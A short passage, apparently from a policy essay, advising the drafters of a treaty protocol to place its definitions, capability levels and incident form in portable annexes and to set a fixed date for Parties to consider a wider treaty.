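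Since nobody knows which of these will happen, the protocol's drafters should write the technical duties so that another treaty could adopt them unchanged. The definitions, capability levels and incident form could go in annexes that hardly mention the Convention. The protocol should also require its Parties to meet by a fixed date, perhaps two years after it opens for signature, to decide whether to propose a wider treaty. This deadline should apply even if the protocol is not yet in force, because otherwise slow ratification would delay the wider treaty too.
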